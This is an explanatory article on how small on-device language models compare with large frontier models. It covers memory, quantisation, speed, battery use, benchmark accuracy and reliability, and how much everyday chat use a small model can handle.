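# Small on-device language models and large frontier models: cost, accuracy and reliability in everyday use

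## What are small on-device models and large frontier models?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Most people encounter one through a chat service such as ChatGPT, where the program runs in a data centre and the answer comes back over the internet. Phone and computer makers now also ship much smaller language models, called on-device models, that run on the user's own device. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given date, and they normally run in data centres. Both kinds work by the same basic method and differ mostly in size, which determines how much memory a model needs and how much computing each answer takes. People disagree about how far size also determines the quality of everyday answers.

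### Tokens and parameters

A program called a tokenizer first splits a question into tokens and converts them into numbers the model can process. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, according to teaching pages from the University of Virginia. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation. A 200-word answer in English takes about 270 rounds. Engineers call this process inference to distinguish it from training, which happens earlier. Most chat software picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

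The model computes the probabilities using its parameters, which Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) defines as the learnable variables, or weights, that training adjusts. During training, a computer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. Whatever the model can reproduce about football or chemistry is spread across many parameters rather than stored in a table of facts. A developer can also give the model documents to answer from, which is called retrieval, but without them the model has only its parameters and the question.

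A larger model needs more memory because all its parameters have to be stored. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 54 GB, the figure given in PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). A larger model also needs more computing, because producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A 27-billion-parameter model therefore performs about 54 billion operations per token, compared with about 6 billion for a 3-billion-parameter model. The conversation also takes up memory, and it takes up more as it grows.

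Two techniques change how a model's parameter count relates to its storage and computation. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so its active parameters determine the computation per answer, while its total parameters still determine the storage. Describing a sparse model therefore requires both counts.

### Three tiers

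Phone-class models, the smallest tier, fit in roughly 8 GB of memory or less after compression. Apple's AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, is a current example. The phone benchmark from the industry group MLCommons (2026) runs models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on Android devices.

An engineer who builds models for phones warns in Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026) that an app on a phone with 8 GB of memory cannot reliably use more than about 2 GB, because the operating system shuts down apps that take too much. A 3-billion-parameter model needs 6 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 1.5 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on such a phone only after heavy compression. Developers cannot simply wait for phones with more memory, because memory has become expensive. The same engineer notes that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less of it than the Pixel 10 Pro.

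Desktop-class models need a laptop, desktop or workstation with more memory than a phone has. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, takes 18 GB at 4 bits per parameter, too much for a phone and for most laptops. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a sparse model with 120 billion parameters, is at the top of this tier and fits on an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory. In July 2026 PrismML compressed its own 27-billion-parameter model, which is based on Qwen3.6 27B, to 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro. A model's tier therefore depends on how much it has been compressed, so its name alone doesn't show which tier it belongs to.

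Frontier models, the third tier, are defined by how they rank against other models, so a model can leave the tier without changing when better ones appear. In November 2026 the tier includes Google's Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a model for the hardest projects. It also includes Claude Fable 5.2, which costs developers $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Frontier models run on data-centre hardware, which generally draws much more power than personal devices. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* puts phones at 2 to 20 watts, laptops and workstations at 15 watts to 2 kilowatts, and data-centre systems at 700 watts to 600 kilowatts, though a data-centre system can serve many people at once.

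Many models fall between the two tiers. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model in Astra's family, runs on OpenAI's servers, and Apple runs server models for requests that its on-device models do not handle. Some writers call these cheaper hosted models "small". French-Owen (2026), in *Small Models Have Arrived*, praises the low price of gpt-5.6-luna, which developers rent from OpenAI by the token. This is good evidence about cheap hosted models, but it does not show what models can do on a phone.

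Researchers also disagree about which models count as "local", which affects how to read their results. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, count a model as local if it has up to 20 billion active parameters, and as frontier if it has at least 100 billion parameters. They reason that active parameters determine how efficiently a model produces each answer, and they check separately whether the whole model fits on the machine. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* instead counts a model as small enough for a phone only if it fits inside 8 GB after quantisation, with room for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens.

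GPT-OSS-120B shows how much these rules differ. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count it as local because it has no more than 20 billion active parameters, though its total parameter count would meet their threshold for a frontier model. It far exceeds the 8 GB limit. It is also the best single local model in their study, so the "local models" in their headline result include one that is much too large for a phone.

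### One question, three answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The paper illustrates the marking with the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as not attempted.

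Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right, so only the Weghorst answer counts toward it. The van Dijk answer is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. It is believable because van Dijk captained the Dutch team in that match. "I don't know" is an abstention. Under these rules, a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, even though the addition is tentative, because it contradicts the reference answer.

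Plain accuracy counts a hallucination the same as an abstention, since neither is a correct answer. But a hallucination leaves the user misinformed, while an abstention prompts them to try a search engine. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

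Giving three different dates is also a failure of reliability, which is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from its average accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering and splits it into four parts. Consistency is whether the model gives the same Weghorst answer every time. Robustness is whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Predictability is whether the model's stated confidence helps the user judge when to trust it. If answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, the model is well calibrated. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, concerns how much harm the failures do. A wrong answer about football does almost none, but wrongly deleting a file may do a lot.

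They measure consistency by taking the share of repeated runs that succeed on each task, p, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. A model that answers every question correctly in nine runs out of ten has an accuracy of 90 percent and a consistency of 0.64. A model that always gets the same nine questions right and the tenth wrong is also 90 percent accurate, but its consistency is 1, the maximum. People can learn to avoid asking the second model the tenth question, but they can't avoid random errors this way.

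Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. They tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, so the result may not apply to one-line factual questions. Similarly, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of Astra ran into unproductive loops and tasks that stopped too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

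### The claim and its three parts

The case for small models in everyday use rests on a claim with three parts:

- Small models are enough for simple lookups.
- Large models are costly and still make mistakes.
- Being right about ninety percent of the time is good enough for some uses and not for others.

The phrase "simple lookup" can mislead, because a question can be easy to ask and mark but very hard to answer from memory. Every SimpleQA question has one short answer that does not change over time. One is about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), which few people would call common knowledge. Many everyday requests, such as shortening an email, are not lookups, and a model's success at them shows little about how well it recalls facts.

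Comparisons between large models can be mistaken for evidence that small models are good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most household purposes. This suggests that everyday requests leave much of a frontier model's ability unused. But Opus 5.5 is also a large hosted model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a 3-billion-parameter model could handle the same tasks.

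A frontier model may get many hard questions wrong and still be more accurate than a phone-class model on every kind of question, hard or easy. The choice between them depends on how much better the frontier model handles the requests people actually make, and whether that difference is worth the price.

### Ninety percent of what?

A score of 90 percent is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were on the test. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA to be hard. Its question writers checked each question against four answers from OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. Scores on SimpleQA are therefore low by design and are a poor guide to the error rate on everyday questions. The same models would score higher on a test about well-known capitals and famous authors. The number of questions also matters. A score of 90 percent on 50 questions is compatible with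 a true rate anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent, while on 4,326 questions the uncertainty is about one point either way.

How answers are scored can change the accuracy figure just as much. A model that attempts 50 out of 100 questions and gets 45 right is 45 percent accurate over all the questions and 90 percent accurate over those it attempted. Wei and colleagues report both figures in their 2024 results, and the two rank GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differently. GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 28.9 percent for Claude. But Claude declined to answer far more often and was more accurate on the questions it attempted. It gave wrong answers to 36.1 percent of all questions, compared with 60.8 percent for GPT-4o.

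If a right answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading rewards models for bluffing. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative that subtracts points for wrong answers. With a nine-point penalty, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so a model scores above zero only if more than 90 percent of the answers it attempts are right. None of the models they tested scored above zero with this penalty.

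Some researchers instead give credit for declining to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a response as accurate if it is a correct answer or a correct abstention. One of its tests consists of 100 questions that the model should decline, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would score 100 percent on it.

Whether an answer is correct can be disputed. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of SimpleQA, lists disputed cases such as a number that is only approximately right or a right answer with extra information. The reference answers can also be wrong, and Wei and colleagues put the error rate of their original test at around 3 percent.

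Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that local models handle 88.7 percent of one-off chat and reasoning queries. For each query, they use the result from whichever of more than 20 models did best, and for chat they count a tie with a large reference model as a success. The best single model, which has 120 billion parameters, handled about 71 percent.

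## How does a language model fit on a phone or a desktop computer?

A language model can run on a device only if its parameters fit in the device's working memory, with room left for the conversation. The memory the parameters need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight (the number of bits in a byte). The same model can therefore need different amounts of memory, depending on how many bits each parameter uses. For example, PrismML publishes one version of Bonsai 27B whose parameters take only three values (−1, 0 and +1, before scaling) and another whose parameters take only two (−1 and +1).

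| Version | Bits per parameter | 27 billion × bits ÷ 8 | Published size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 16 | 54 GB | 54 GB |
| Good 4-bit build | 4 in name | 13.5 GB | 18 GB |
| Three-valued Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.8 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Two-valued Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.8 GB | 3.9 GB |

The 4-bit build is 18 GB, which works out to about 5.3 bits per parameter rather than 4. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, explain that low-bit builds usually keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Their example is a small model whose "2-bit" builds take between 2.82 and 3.62 bits per parameter.

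The three-valued Bonsai also takes more space in practice than the table shows. PrismML's download page, *Ternary Bonsai 27B*, lists it at about 7.2 GB as deployed. The likely reason is that each three-valued parameter is stored in two bits, which could hold four values, as Sukthanker and Cameron found in a smaller Bonsai model. At two bits per parameter plus a small overhead for scaling, 27 billion parameters take up 7.2 GB.

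An iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use about 6 GB, according to PrismML. Only the two-valued version fits with room to spare, and it leaves about 2.1 GB for everything else, mostly the running conversation. The software stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał (2026) puts the size of this cache for a closely related model at about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. If Bonsai needs about the same, a conversation of that length would not fit in the remaining 2.1 GB.

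PrismML therefore compresses the conversation too. Its *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit* describes storing the conversation at 4 bits instead of 16, which would reduce 32,000 tokens to about 0.6 GB. The model's design also saves memory. According to PrismML's *Bonsai 27B*, about three quarters of the model's attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, is "linear", which means it keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a record for every token. Even so, PrismML's advertised maximum of 262,000 tokens would take about 4.7 GB on these assumptions, more than twice the memory the phone has left.

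### Why speed depends on memory

A processor has to read all of an ordinary model's parameters from memory for each token it produces, and this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. Tokens per second therefore cannot exceed the memory bandwidth (the bytes the memory can deliver per second) divided by the bytes of parameters read per token. With a bandwidth of 100 GB per second, a 54 GB model can produce at most 1.9 tokens per second, and a 3.9 GB model at most 26.

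The same formula also gives the rate at which a device moves data, if the model's speed is known. PrismML reports about 44 tokens per second for the two-valued Bonsai on a laptop with Apple's M5 Pro chip, and about 11 on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Multiplying these speeds by 3.9 GB gives 172 GB per second for the laptop and 43 for the phone, so each device's memory must be at least that fast.

Other measurements on the M5 Pro fit this well. The three-valued version reads 7.2 GB per token and runs at about 26 tokens per second, which makes 187 GB per second. *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a user's measurement of 22 tokens per second, or 169 GB per second, for a later Bonsai run from a 7.67 GB file on an M5 Pro desktop. File size therefore predicts speed quite closely on this chip. An 18 GB build should run at about 10 tokens per second there. On the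 phone it would run at 2.4, if the phone had the memory to hold it. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes 1.5 GB, could reach about 29 tokens per second on the same phone.

The amount of data read per token predicts speed less well when two formats need different amounts of work to unpack. Bartlett (2026), in *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, compared Bonsai 2, the September successor, with a 4-bit build of the same Qwen model on a desktop graphics card. Bonsai 2 reads 7.2 GB per token against 17.9 GB, so it should have been 2.5 times as fast, but it was 1.84 times as fast (77.6 tokens per second against 42.1). Bartlett attributes the gap to the work of unpacking the three-valued parameters. *Bonsai 27B*, a page of notes on a personal website, mentions several users who saw no gain in speed over an ordinary 4-bit build.

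Compression does much less to shorten the time a model takes to read a prompt. The software can process many prompt tokens in each pass through the parameters, so the speed of the arithmetic is the limit. In Bartlett's test, Bonsai 2 read prompts only 4 percent faster than the 4-bit build. Someone who pastes in a long document and asks for a one-line summary will notice little benefit from a smaller model file, provided the larger one fits in memory.

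### How quantisation works

Quantisation replaces each parameter with a short code and keeps some extra information for turning the codes back into approximate numbers. In Bonsai's format and in the one that Sukthanker and Cameron use, the procedure goes like this:

1. Divide the parameters into groups of 128.
2. Choose one scale for each group, a number that reflects how large its parameters are.
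3. Divide each parameter by the scale and round the result to the nearest allowed value.
4. Store the rounded codes and the scale. When the model runs, multiply each code by its scale.

Suppose four parameters are 0.42, −0.05, −0.38 and 0.11, and the scale is 0.40. With three allowed values, their codes are +1, 0, −1 and 0. The model multiplies these by the scale and computes with 0.40, 0, −0.40 and 0, so the large parameters barely change and the small ones become zero. With only two allowed values, +1 and −1, there is no zero, so small parameters get the same magnitude as large ones. The best scale is then 0.24, and the four parameters become 0.24, −0.24, −0.24 and 0.24, each off by at least 0.13.

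This also explains the fractional bit counts in the table. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of information. Each group of 128 parameters shares a 16-bit scale, which adds 0.125 bits per parameter and brings the total to about 1.71. A choice between two values needs exactly one bit, so the total with the scale is 1.125.

The rounding error falls quickly as the number of allowed values grows. For parameters that follow a bell curve, Sukthanker and Cameron calculate a mean squared error of 0.187 times the variance with three values and 0.038 times with the eight values that 3 bits allow. They consider formats above 3 bits close to lossless. Migdał's test supports this for one model, Qwen3.8 27B. A 17 GB 4-bit build matched the full 55 GB model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks. A 10.7 GB 2-bit build did somewhat worse, and a 6.2 GB 1-bit build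 scored around chance on graduate-level science questions.

Getting useful answers below 3 bits per parameter takes more than rounding. One method, GPTQ, rounds the parameters in a layer one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. Another method gives more bits to the layers where rounding does the most damage. Quantisation-aware training takes the most computation. Developers continue training the model with rounded parameters so that it learns to work with them. Apple used this method to compress its third-generation models.

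### What compression costs

PrismML tested both versions of Bonsai 27B on 15 benchmarks. The average score fell from 85.0 for the original Qwen model to 80.5 with three-valued parameters and 76.1 with two-valued ones. The company describes this as retaining 95 and 90 percent of the original score, and in its press release it claims "more than" 95 and 90 percent. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* gives the exact figures as 94.6 and 89.5 percent.

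Someone relying on the answers may care more about the failures. Subtracting each score from 100 gives a rough error rate:

| Benchmarks | Original | Three-valued | Two-valued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 | 15.0 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| Maths | 4.7 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Coding | 11.3 | 14.0 | 18.1 |
| Knowledge and science | 16.9 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| Tool use | 20.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Following instructions | 21.6 | 28.2 | 34.2 |
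| Images | 27.4 | 34.8 | 40.4 |

A model that retains 90 percent of the original's score makes 59 percent more errors. PrismML's description of maths and coding as "nearly untouched" is defensible. Maths errors rise by 77 percent in the two-valued version, but the original makes so few that this adds fewer than four errors per hundred questions. The claim that tool use "stays within a few points" is harder to accept, because the three-valued version loses 6 points and the two-valued version, which is made for phones, loses 14. The two-valued version fails at tool use one time in three, compared with one in five for the original.

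An average over benchmarks can also hide a large drop on some tasks. Sukthanker and Cameron compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter model to about 2 bits several times, each time leaving out one or more steps of their method. The model's average over seven standard tests stayed between 53.7 and 54.8. On MATH-500, a set of math problems that require long reasoning, leaving out steps of the method cut the score from 43.0 to as low as 28.4. The standard tests mostly check whether a single next token is likely, so they can't detect a model whose reasoning goes wrong after a thousand tokens.

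PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported in September 2026 that the new three-valued model kept 98.2 percent of the original model's average score, and called it practically "lossless". Two months later, the comparison table in PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* showed that Bonsai 2 had larger losses on longer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software problems, the original scored 80.6 and Bonsai 2 scored 60.8. On AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by operating apps, the score fell from 93.2 to 51.2. PrismML points out that small errors build up over many steps. The newer version, Bonsai 2.5, recovers most of the loss, scoring 75.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 90.5 on AppWorld.

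These are all PrismML's own measurements. Two days after Bonsai 2.5 came out, Cornelißen noted that nobody had yet repeated them independently. Early users gave mixed reports. One ran eight long tasks, and Bonsai 2.5 solved five, as many as Bonsai 2 but in 29 percent less time. Another asked for a simple loan calculator on a laptop and got an unusable result.

Bartlett ran a more detailed test, in which Bonsai 2 and the 4-bit build each classified 47 messages by which tool to use, which mode to work in, and how much of the earlier conversation mattered. The 4-bit build got all three right for 19 messages and Bonsai 2 for 12. The two models tied on the choice of tool, and Bonsai 2 did slightly better on the mode. It did worse only in judging how much of the earlier conversation mattered, where it got 18 right and the 4-bit build got 28. Forty-seven messages are too few for firm conclusions,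 and Bartlett switched off the step-by-step reasoning that PrismML's benchmarks use. But in most of the errors, Bonsai 2 failed to notice that a message referred to something said earlier, and chance alone is unlikely to produce that pattern.

Larger models seem to tolerate compression better. Sukthanker and Cameron compressed a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, and its MATH-500 score fell only from 97.5 to 94.8. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) found that converting the weights of a model with about 0.75 billion parameters to three values damaged its abilities unevenly and left it unsuitable as a general replacement for the original, though the paper attributes part of the damage to the short retraining. For a phone with 4 GB to spare, a heavily compressed large model may therefore be a better choice than a lightly compressed small one,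 at least for reasoning.

### Training a small model on a large one

Distillation improves a small model without adding parameters. Developers train the small model, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher generates answers to many questions, and developers train the student on those answers as they would on any other text.

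A more informative form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary training data only shows that the next word is "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. The student adjusts its parameters until its own probabilities are close to these, so it also learns from this one example which wrong answers are plausible.

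Developers also use distillation to repair quantised models, with the uncompressed version as the teacher. In *RoleQ* (2026), compressing an 8-billion-parameter model to about 2.2 bits per parameter lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 76.8 to 56.0. Distillation raised the score to 62.8, recovering about a third of the loss. The gains can be larger for reasoning. Sukthanker and Cameron's 1.7-billion-parameter model, stored in a file of only 0.52 GB, improved from 46.7 to 73.0 on the maths test MATH-500 after further training on written-out reasoning.

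A phone model sometimes needs a different design from its teacher, as well as a smaller size. Separate Concerns, written by a mobile engineer, describes shrinking individual layers by distillation and, in some cases, writing a new model that suits phone hardware and distilling the entire original into it. A student can learn its teacher's style and methods this way, but it has far fewer parameters for storing facts.

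### Sparse models and flash storage

A sparse model's memory use depends on all its weights, but its speed depends on the smaller share it reads for each token. In the usual design, called a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The parent model of *Millie 2* (2026) has 48 layers with 512 experts each. In each layer, the router picks ten experts per token and one more is always active, so only eleven count toward the bytes read per token.

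Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced uses this to put a 20-billion-parameter model on personal devices. Apple's announcement doesn't give the number of bits per parameter, but assuming 4, the model would take 10 GB, too much to keep in a phone's working memory along with everything else. For each token, it reads only the 1 to 4 billion active parameters, which would take 0.5 to 2 GB. Bonsai's speed implies that a current iPhone can read 43 GB per second, which would allow roughly 20 to 85 tokens per second, compared with about 4 if every token used all 20 billion parameters.

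Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, the slower and much larger memory that holds photos and apps, and copies the experts it needs into working memory. Flash is too slow for the usual kind of routing, which can choose different experts for each token. If each new token needed 0.5 GB of different experts and the flash delivered 3 GB per second, copying would add about a sixth of a second per token, or 45 seconds for a 200-word answer. Copying the experts once, at the start, would add about a sixth of a second in total.

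Apple therefore chooses experts per prompt. While the device reads the request, a small part of the model selects a set of experts, and the software combines them with a large group of shared experts that stay in working memory. The result is an ordinary, smaller model that writes the answer. During a long answer, the model reselects its experts from time to time. Apple also fixes the number of active parameters for each use in advance. Dictation, for example, uses 1 billion. The likely drawback is that all parts of a request that mixes several kinds of work must use the same experts until the next reselection, whereas a per-token router could switch experts at each token.

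Other researchers have tried to make per-token routing work from flash. *Paging the Experts* (2026) presents Routide, software that loads the experts of a publicly available sparse model from an iPhone's storage as needed. *Millie 2* streams a model with 177 billion parameters on phones. These projects show that a phone can run a model many times larger than its memory if the user is willing to wait. They don't refute Apple's objection, which is about speed.

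Apple's announcement leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the design, including the model's speed, the memory it occupies and the share of experts that are always active. The company promised a technical report with updated evaluations for later in summer 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The report on the previous generation (Apple, 2025) came out on 17 July 2025.

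### Speed, battery and heat on current phones

The two-valued Bonsai generates 11 tokens, or about eight words, per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, which is faster than most people read. A 200-word answer takes about 25 seconds. gmagazine, citing PrismML's whitepaper, gives a figure of 672 tokens per 1 percent of an iPhone's charge. At that rate, the answer would use about 0.4 percent of the battery, and a full charge would last for about 67,000 tokens, or an hour and 40 minutes of continuous writing.

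Those numbers are for answers the model writes without reasoning first. PrismML measured its benchmark scores with the model reasoning at length before each answer. In Migdał's test of the related Qwen3.8 27B, the best results on graduate-level science questions took around 8,000 tokens of reasoning per question. On the iPhone, that would take 12 minutes and use 12 percent of the battery. Everyday questions need much less reasoning, but a phone user who wants quick replies will have to switch most of it off, and the published scores will then no longer apply.

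Heat probably makes the sustained speed lower than the measured speed. Nearly all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat, and phones slow their processors down when they get too warm. Running Bonsai 2 27B draws 27.5 watts on the graphics part of an M5 Pro laptop chip, according to PrismML's documentation. That is more than a whole phone draws, which Artificial Analysis puts at 2 to 20 watts.

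Artificial Analysis compares small models on two phones, the iPhone 17 Pro and Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra. It reports how long each model takes to read a 1,024-token prompt and write a 256-token response, which is a more realistic measure than writing speed alone. Liquid AI, which makes some of the models in the comparison, takes the measurements, though Artificial Analysis says it has independently validated the process. One version of the benchmark limits the time to one minute, which is consistent with the mobile engineer's observation that people are even less willing to wait on a phone than on a computer. The engineer also reports that the first time a large model starts, a phone sometimes needs more than a minute to prepare it for the phone's chip.

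Both phones in the comparison are expensive models with 12 GB of memory, so the results are a poor guide to the phones most people own. According to the notes in *Bonsai 27B*, one app for running the model, Locally AI, requires an iPhone 17 Pro or Pro Max. Apple restricts AFM 3 Core Advanced to what it calls its "most capable" systems, without naming them. Bonsai 2 and 2.5 improve on the original, but their 27-billion-parameter versions come only with three-valued parameters. PrismML lists the iPhone among the devices that can run Bonsai 2.5, but a 5.9 GB model would leave almost none of the 6 GB allowance for a conversation.

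Other phones need smaller models, such as Apple's AFM 3 Core or the smallest Bonsai 2, which has 2 billion parameters and takes up 0.43 GB. The mobile engineer expects to have 2 GB available on an 8 GB phone. That is enough for at most 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and fewer once the conversation takes up some of the memory.

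## How much of everyday use can a small model handle?

A 4-billion-parameter model may handle one request well and fail at the next, so its usefulness depends on what people ask. The best public evidence of what they ask is a September 2025 working paper on messages from personal ChatGPT accounts, by researchers at OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming. The paper draws on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. GPT-5 sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no person read the messages. The researchers then merged the topics into broader categories.

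Three categories made up 77 percent of ChatGPT use by mid-2025: practical guidance at about 29 percent, and information-seeking and writing at 24 percent each, according to United Nations University's summary of the paper. Practical guidance means advice fitted to the person, such as a workout plan or help with homework. Information-seeking is the category closest to web search, and its share rose from 14 percent a year earlier, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Writing includes drafting, editing and translation. Programming made up only about 4 percent of use.

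The mix of uses has shifted since then. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) now covers messages up to September 2026. Practical advice is still the most common use, at 28.1 percent, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), and coding help accounts for 4.6 percent. Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) puts information-seeking at about one message in five, roughly level with writing. Practical advice, information-seeking and writing therefore make up about 70 percent of messages. Some of the share they lost went to images and other media, which reached 7.8 percent by the middle of the year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that work use also fell, from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of requests. The data leave out company accounts and OpenAI's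 coding tool Codex, so they understate business and technical use.

Small models are most likely to succeed at requests that include the material to work on, such as an email to shorten or a paragraph to translate. In about two thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to change text they supply, according to United Nations University. If that proportion still holds, these requests make up about 14 percent of all messages. Practical guidance and information-seeking make up nearly half, and for these the model usually has to supply the knowledge itself. People who know they are talking to a small model may ask for different things than ChatGPT users do, and the data don't cover built-in phone features such as dictation.

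### A million prompts and more than 20 models

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tried to measure directly how many requests a local model can handle. Their study takes its name from its energy measurements, but its coverage figures have become the usual evidence that small models are good enough. The researchers combined four sets of questions:

- **WildChat:** 500,000 real prompts that people sent to ChatGPT.
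- **NaturalReasoning:** 500,000 questions that need reasoning, many of them in science and mathematics.
- **MMLU-Pro:** 12,000 exam questions on many subjects, with ten answer choices each.
- **SuperGPQA:** 26,500 graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

Only WildChat resembles everyday use, but the researchers removed prompts that were not in English, made no sense or were longer than 32,000 characters. Nearly half of the remaining prompts concern arts, design, entertainment and media. Every request is a single message with no follow-up.

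The other three sets have answer keys. Chat prompts mostly don't, so the researchers used a comparison:

1. Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, writes a reference answer.
2. The local model answers the same prompt.
3. A third model, the judge, writes its own answer and decides whether the prompt has a single correct outcome. If in doubt, it treats the prompt as open-ended.
4. The judge compares the two answers. For technical prompts it considers only correctness. For open-ended ones it also weighs helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity.
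5. The local model succeeds if the judge prefers its answer or calls a tie.

The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one appendix and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it compared other models' answers with its own.

### What the 88.7 percent counts

The study's headline figure uses the result from whichever local model did best on each request. To match it at home, a user would have to install all of the 20-odd models, plus software that could always pick the best one for a request in advance.

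Pooling models also raises the score through luck, because the pool gets 20 attempts at each question. A program that guesses at random gets 10 percent of MMLU-Pro right. If 20 such programs guess independently, at least one is right on 88 percent of the questions (1 − 0.9²⁰). Luck contributes far less than this to the study's result, because real models do much better than chance and tend to make the same mistakes.

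Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the local pool beats the frontier models on three of the four sets, and they attribute this to the larger number of local models. The comparison also appears to favor the local pool by letting it choose a model for each question, while the frontier side used one model per set. The frontier scores on those three sets (82.9, 66.5 and 87.4 percent) exactly match those of the best single frontier model on each.

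The figure for NaturalReasoning is also in doubt. The pool's coverage there is 88.3 percent in the main results, but what seems to be the same quantity is 63.0 percent in a breakdown by field. With the lower figure, the average over the four sets would be about 83 percent.

Results for single models are a better guide, since most people will run only one. On average, GPT-OSS-120B handled 71.4 percent of requests, Qwen3-14B 60.0 percent, Qwen3-8B 57.5 percent, and Qwen3-4B, which fits most comfortably on a phone, 49.6 percent. The number in each name is the parameter count in billions.

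These averages weight the four sets equally, regardless of size. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.9 percent on chat, 64.9 on NaturalReasoning, 80.4 on MMLU-Pro and 51.5 on SuperGPQA, for an average of 71.4. Three quarters of the weight therefore goes to reasoning problems and exams, which few people ask their phones to do. For everyday requests, the chat scores alone are a better guide.

### Chat scores for single models

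An appendix to the study lists scores for several models on each set. Some differ from the main results by up to four points, but the overall pattern is clear:

| Model | Chat | Natural-Reasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (frontier in 2025) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 87.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5 (frontier in 2025) | 81.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.2 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 55.3 |
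| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 51.8 |

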